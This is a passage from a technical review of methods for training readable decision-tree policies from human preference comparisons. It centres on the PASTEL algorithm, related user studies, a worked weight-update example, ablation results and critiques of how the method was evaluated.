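Milani and colleagues argue that some properties, such as tree length, belong only to the whole policy, because a limit on the total number of nodes can't be split into separate limits for each part of the tree. Fairness is another such property. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups and approves 100 loans in total. A single approval doesn't show whether the split is 50 to 50 or 80 to 20. Unlike tree length, the split appears in the policy's behaviour, so people could see it in a large enough sample of decisions. But it is hard to express in a reward that adds up separate decisions,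 because a bonus for each approval in the disadvantaged group would keep raising the total reward after the split was even.

Some preferences that the task's reward ignores can be learned without comparing whole policies. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which a speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and sends numbers to a listener, who has to pick those balls. Any of the 120 one-to-one codes between numbers and balls can earn full reward, but people prefer the one where "1" means ball 1, "2" means ball 2, and so on. Different codes produce different messages, so ordinary comparisons of trajectories could teach this preference. Srivastava and colleagues instead had a language model write rules for the listener based on successful and unsuccessful games. Agents guided by these rules learned the code that people prefer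 without any human comparisons.

### Asking people what they can read

Before anyone tried this with policies, researchers put people in the loop to choose readable classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured how quickly people could use a model:

1. Train hundreds of varied decision trees and keep those that are accurate enough.
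2. Show people one of the trees with eight cases, ask what the tree predicts for each, and time the answers.
3. Estimate the response times for the other trees, assuming that trees which rely on similar features take similar time.
4. Test the tree with the best optimistic estimate next, which favours trees that look quick or whose times are uncertain. Repeat for ten rounds.

One set of trees classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and another predicted whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year. Response times fell over the rounds in both tasks, by more than practice could explain. The search ended with the tree that had the fewest nodes and shortest paths for mushrooms, and with the one that used the fewest features for incomes. A developer who had picked one of these measures in advance for both tasks would have used the wrong measure for at least one of them.

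Lage and colleagues also cite a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. In simulations, Lage and colleagues found that measuring the right property on a few cases could be better than measuring the wrong one exactly. Machine-learning researchers answered the questions in the main study. In a pilot with online crowd workers, response times varied so much between people that the method would have been too expensive.

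Nobody in the study compared two trees, and answering quickly is not the same as expressing a preference. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) asked people to compare formulas that predicted house prices or credit risk. They searched for accurate and readable formulas with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of candidates and keeps the best. During the search, a person saw two formulas at a time and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A small neural network learned from the clicks and supplied the readability score for the search.

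The 61 participants were engineering students, and each run took about ten minutes. At the end, they compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used a fixed measure of readability, without knowing which were which. The type of search made little difference for simple formulas. For more complex ones, the students preferred the personalised house-price formulas to those from a search for short formulas by about 20 percentage points, but for credit risk they preferred the short ones by about 7 points. The students' ideas of readability were similar on average, though some pairs disagreed strongly.

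In a 2024 follow-up, *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues described formulas in a more general way so that the method could later work on trees and rules too. The result was worse than in 2021, as the 42 participants tended to prefer the formulas made without their input. A more flexible description of what people might care about needs more answers, but participants gave only about 50 per run, compared with about 100 in 2021. In simulations, the network usually ranked formulas poorly with so few answers.

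### How PASTEL trains a tree

In October 2025, Milani and colleagues published PASTEL (Preference Aligned Selection of Trees via Evolutionary Learning), which they describe as the first algorithm to use preference feedback to train interpretable policies. It works as follows:

1. Train a neural policy on the task's reward, and copy it into a varied set of decision trees with VIPER, using different limits on depth.
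2. Describe each tree by a short list of features, such as its average reward and its depth.
3. Set aside every tree that is no better than some other tree on any feature and worse on at least one.
4. Pick two of the remaining trees and ask the user which is better.
5. Update three separate estimates of how much the user cares about each feature.
6. For each estimate, run an evolutionary search for trees that score highly under it. Go back to step 3 with the new trees.

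After the last query, the three estimates vote on which tree to recommend.

The score in steps 5 and 6 is the policy-level utility. If $f_\pi$ is the list of features of policy $\pi$ and $\theta$ the list of weights, the utility is

$$v(\pi) = \theta \cdot f_\pi = \sum_k \theta_k f_{\pi,k}.$$

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues also scored policies with a weighted sum of features, but all their features described behaviour. Here a feature can be anything a program can calculate about the policy, so the 16-leaf tree and the two-leaf tree can get different scores. Busa-Fekete and colleagues combined an evolutionary search with comparisons of whole policies, but could not reuse the answers after the search produced new policies. Here the answers are about features, so they apply to every new tree.

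A separate literature studies how to learn the weights of known objectives. Drago and colleagues call this the dual of their own problem, in which the objectives themselves are unknown. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) gives algorithms with theoretical guarantees for learning the weights from comparisons of policies. But its objectives are all rewards that the agent collects as it acts, which excludes the length of a tree.

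Step 3 is *Pareto filtering*. Suppose the features are performance and negative depth, both scaled, so higher is better for each. Tree A has features (1.0, −0.8), tree B (0.9, −0.2) and tree C (0.9, −0.5). C performs as well as B but is deeper, so the program removes it. Comparing B with C would only confirm that the user likes shallow trees, whereas choosing between A and B shows how much performance the user would give up for a shallower tree.

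To choose which pair of trees to ask about, the program calculates how each possible answer would change each of its three estimates of the weights. It picks the pair for which the two answers would leave the weights pointing in the most different directions, averaged over the three estimates. Milani and colleagues describe this as a measure of uncertainty about the answer. However, the two resulting sets of weights always differ by the step size times the difference in the trees' features, regardless of how confident the prediction was. The rule therefore seems to favour pairs of very different trees more than pairs for which the answer is hard to predict.

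Decision trees don't provide gradients, so step 6 uses a search that doesn't need them. The program picks each of two parents by drawing a few trees at random and keeping the one with the highest estimated utility. It may swap a branch of one parent for a branch of the other. It then mutates both by changing a test or an action, regrowing a branch to imitate recorded examples, or replacing a branch with a single action. Measuring a tree's reward takes many runs, so the program concentrates the runs on some of the candidates.

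### One answer, worked through

Suppose the current estimate gives performance and shallowness equal weight, $\theta = (0.5, 0.5)$. Tree A has a utility of $0.5 \times 1.0 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.10$, and tree B has a utility of $0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the user will choose B with probability $\sigma(0.25) = 0.56$.

If the user does choose B, the program moves the weights in the direction of B's features minus A's, by an amount that depends on how surprising the answer was:

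$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\big(1 - \sigma(v(B) - v(A))\big)\,(f_B - f_A).$$

With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5, this gives

$$(0.5,\ 0.5) + 0.5 \times 0.44 \times (-0.1,\ 0.6) = (0.48,\ 0.63).$$

The weight on shallowness has grown, and the weight on performance has shrunk slightly. If the user had chosen A, the weights would have become (0.53, 0.33). The update is one step of the logistic regression that fits reward models with known features, applied to properties of policies instead of segments.

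The estimates are easy to inspect because each is one number per feature. A user who sees a weight of 0.63 on shallowness can object that they care more about performance than that weight implies. The weights don't show whether the recommended tree satisfies the user's preferences, so the system also displays each candidate's features and its score under each estimate. *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop* had earlier used a tree to show people how much of their advice an agent had followed. Its evaluation included a study with 20 people.

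### Tests with simulated users

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on the cart and pole (CartPole) and on the three-lane road with potholes (PotholeWorld). Each tree had four features: its reward, its depth, its number of leaves, and a 1 or 0 indicating whether it tested a particular variable (in CartPole) or took a particular action (in PotholeWorld).

A synthetic labeller simulated 35 users in each task. Each user divided a total weight of 1 among the four features in steps of 0.25, which allows exactly 35 combinations. The labeller answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, with some noise. The budget was 20 queries in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld, with three runs per user.

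PASTEL's recommended trees had substantially higher utility for these users than those of two other methods. The first, VIPER, picks the tree with the highest reward without querying the user. The second is a series of duels, in which the user compares the current favourite with a random challenger and keeps the winner. In PotholeWorld, the duels produced a good tree early on, but further queries brought little improvement. PASTEL took about five minutes for 20 queries, compared with about one minute for the duels.

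Beating VIPER means little, because many of the simulated users put little or no weight on reward. Of the 35 ways to divide the weight, 15 give reward none and another 10 give it only a quarter. A user who cared only about depth, for example, would most prefer a CartPole tree that always pushes left, even though it lets the pole fall.

Removing parts of PASTEL one at a time is more informative. The scores run from 0 for the worst tree to 1 for the best.

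| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees, only the starting set | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All queries first, then one search | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random queries | 0.971 | 0.988 |

Choosing queries carefully made almost no difference, as was also true for many of the reward models for robots. Most pairs of trees are probably informative enough when there are only four weights to learn. In CartPole, the ability to create new trees mattered most.

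In PotholeWorld, alternating between queries and searches mattered most. Milani and colleagues explain that the starting trees were poor, so a user comparing only those teaches the program less about what they want. But the version with no new trees also compared only the starting set, and it scored 0.935, well above 0.716. A likely explanation is that a rough estimate of the weights is good enough for choosing among existing trees, but a search can find new trees that exploit the estimate's errors. This resembles the overoptimisation of frozen reward models, and new queries about the latest trees seem to prevent it here too.

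### What the tests leave open

Milani and colleagues deliberately used no human participants, partly because they worry that researchers burden participants with studies that don't serve the research goal. They wanted to know how preferences could be used in training a policy, and relied on earlier work for how people answer comparisons.

The simulated users suit the method very well, though, because their preferences are weighted sums of exactly the four features that the program uses. A real user might insist on a reward of at least 450 and, once that is met, care only about length, which no weighted sum of reward and length can express. A developer could add a feature for passing the threshold, but would have to think of it first. A user who finds the pole's angle easier to understand than its velocity has a preference that depth and leaf counts don't capture. If the right feature is missing,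 the program will attribute the choice to another one.

Pareto filtering also requires someone to decide in advance whether higher or lower values of each feature are better. If the program is set to favor shallower trees, it will filter out a longer tree that performs equally well, even for the doctors who preferred longer trees.

Milani and colleagues set the top of the 0-to-1 scale by running PASTEL's evolutionary search with the user's true weights, and the bottom by running it with those weights reversed. A score of 0.987 therefore means that PASTEL did nearly as well as the same search did with the true weights. It doesn't show how close the search came to the best possible tree.

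The test of robustness to mistaken answers is hard to interpret. The paper simulates users with a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies the difference in utility by a factor $\beta$, and it calls $\beta = 10$ easy, $\beta = 30$ medium and $\beta = 50$ hard. But a larger $\beta$ means *less* noise, as with the simulated labellers in B-Pref. If two trees differ in utility by 0.1, the user picks the better one 73 percent of the time at $\beta = 10$ and 99 percent of the time at $\beta = 50$. Either the labels are in the wrong order or the experiments used a different formula. PASTEL beat the duels at all three settings, so the conclusion may well hold. But if the printed formula is right, the main tests already used the noisiest answers, and the medium and hard settings made mistakes less likely.

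It is also unclear how much the queries add to a simpler procedure, in which the program searches for a good spread of trees without asking anything and the user then picks from the list. Virgolin and colleagues offered their users such a collection at the end of each run. Pareto filtering keeps the list short, and a person may well prefer looking through a dozen trees to answering 20 questions. Queries should help more when there are many features and the list gets long, but then the program has more weights to learn. The experience of Nadizar and colleagues suggests that 20 to 40 answers may not be enough for a richer description.

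PASTEL learns the task from the benchmark's reward, not from people. It uses this reward both to train the neural policy and as one of the four features. The comparisons only determine how much of that reward the user would trade for other properties.

### Can people compare policies?

A user of PASTEL could compare trees by looking at the trees themselves, their features, or clips of their behavior. Comparing features alone takes seconds, but the user then sees only a description of each tree and can't discover that the tree itself is confusing. Existing user studies mostly cover people watching clips or reading one model at a time.

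*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied whether people can tell when a policy has got worse. In a small grid world, an agent collected coloured balls and tried to avoid lava. Participants knew how many points everything was worth. They corrected the agent's moves, and the program switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. There were five such rounds, and the analysis covered 280 people.

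How accurately people chose between the policies depended on which board they saw. When the new policy was worse on average over 18 boards, people who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. The corrected board was better for judging whether the agent had improved on that board, and people who saw it felt they understood the effect of their feedback better, but they made worse decisions about the policy as a whole.

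This is a problem for any method that has people judge policies from a few clips. Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had warned them it might not. Showing the most revealing board is a good remedy in an experiment, but the program used the true score to find that board. When people's preferences are unknown, a program could instead look for situations where the policies act most differently, but those differences might not be the ones that matter to the user.

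People find some differences in behavior hard to see. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), 30 people read lists of simple action labels from game characters and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each list. They were right in 68 percent of 900 judgments. For half of the 30 lists, at least 80 percent of people chose correctly, but for five lists fewer than 40 percent did.

Reading the policy avoids having to choose clips, because a decision tree covers every situation. But a person who can follow a tree may still not know which of two trees is better. In the *ReShap* user study (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), participants use a readable policy to work out what the agent will do in a given state. This tests understanding, as Lage and colleagues' timed questions did. Virgolin and colleagues' formula comparisons are closer to a PASTEL query, but the students who made them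 didn't know what the variables meant and judged only how the formulas looked. Nobody in these studies read two decision-tree policies and said which they would rather use.

### Four routes to a readable agent

PASTEL is one of several methods that use human comparisons and produce a result that is at least partly readable. The methods differ in what people compare and which part of the result they can read.

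| Route | What comparisons can express | Where preferences can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a reward to clips, train a neural policy on it, copy the policy into a tree | Which behaviour is better | In fitting the reward, in training, and again in copying |
| Train a readable policy on clip comparisons with gradients | Which behaviour is better, within what the chosen form can do | In fitting the comparisons, and in turning a soft tree into a hard one |
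| Fit a readable reward to clips and train a neural policy on it | Which behaviour is better, in terms people can check | In simplifying the reward, and in a policy that people can't read |
| Learn a policy-level utility and search for trees | How to trade performance against length and other properties | In the choice of features, the weighted sum and the search |

Copying a neural policy is the most developed route, since it joins two well-tested steps. Qian and colleagues recently used the copying step on Atari games, with policies trained on the game's own reward. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each neural policy and fitted decision trees and two kinds of weighted sum to its actions, and the trees generally did best. However, the trees test 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and those numbers have no obvious meaning to a reader. On this route, the person who compared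 the clips also has no say in which mistakes the copy makes. VIPER's weighting of states depends on the reward, so if the learned reward understates how bad it is to break a glass, the tree may copy the policy badly when a glass could break.

Milani and colleagues note that if a readable policy can be trained with gradients, the standard preference methods apply directly. Contrastive preference learning, for example, could adjust a soft tree until it predicts which segments people chose. The policy would then be readable in form without a separate copying step. But hardening the tree can ruin the policy, as it did in Lunar Lander. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which avoids this problem by optimising an ordinary decision tree directly in the task. SYMPOL could presumably use a learned reward instead of a hand-written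 one. The identical-trajectories argument still applies, because clips of a readable policy reveal no more about its length than clips of any other policy.

A reward tree is the weakest route for someone who needs to predict the agent's next action, as the RoboCar example showed.

Of the four routes, only the policy-level utility can capture a preference between two trees that behave identically. It is also the only one that needs a good reward to have been written already, a need that learning from comparisons was meant to remove. The routes can be combined. People could first compare clips to train a reward model, which could then supply the performance feature for PASTEL. Users would then answer questions about both what the agent should achieve and how simple its policy should be. The evolutionary search would be optimising a learned reward and could exploit its flaws, so people would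 still need to watch what the recommended trees do.
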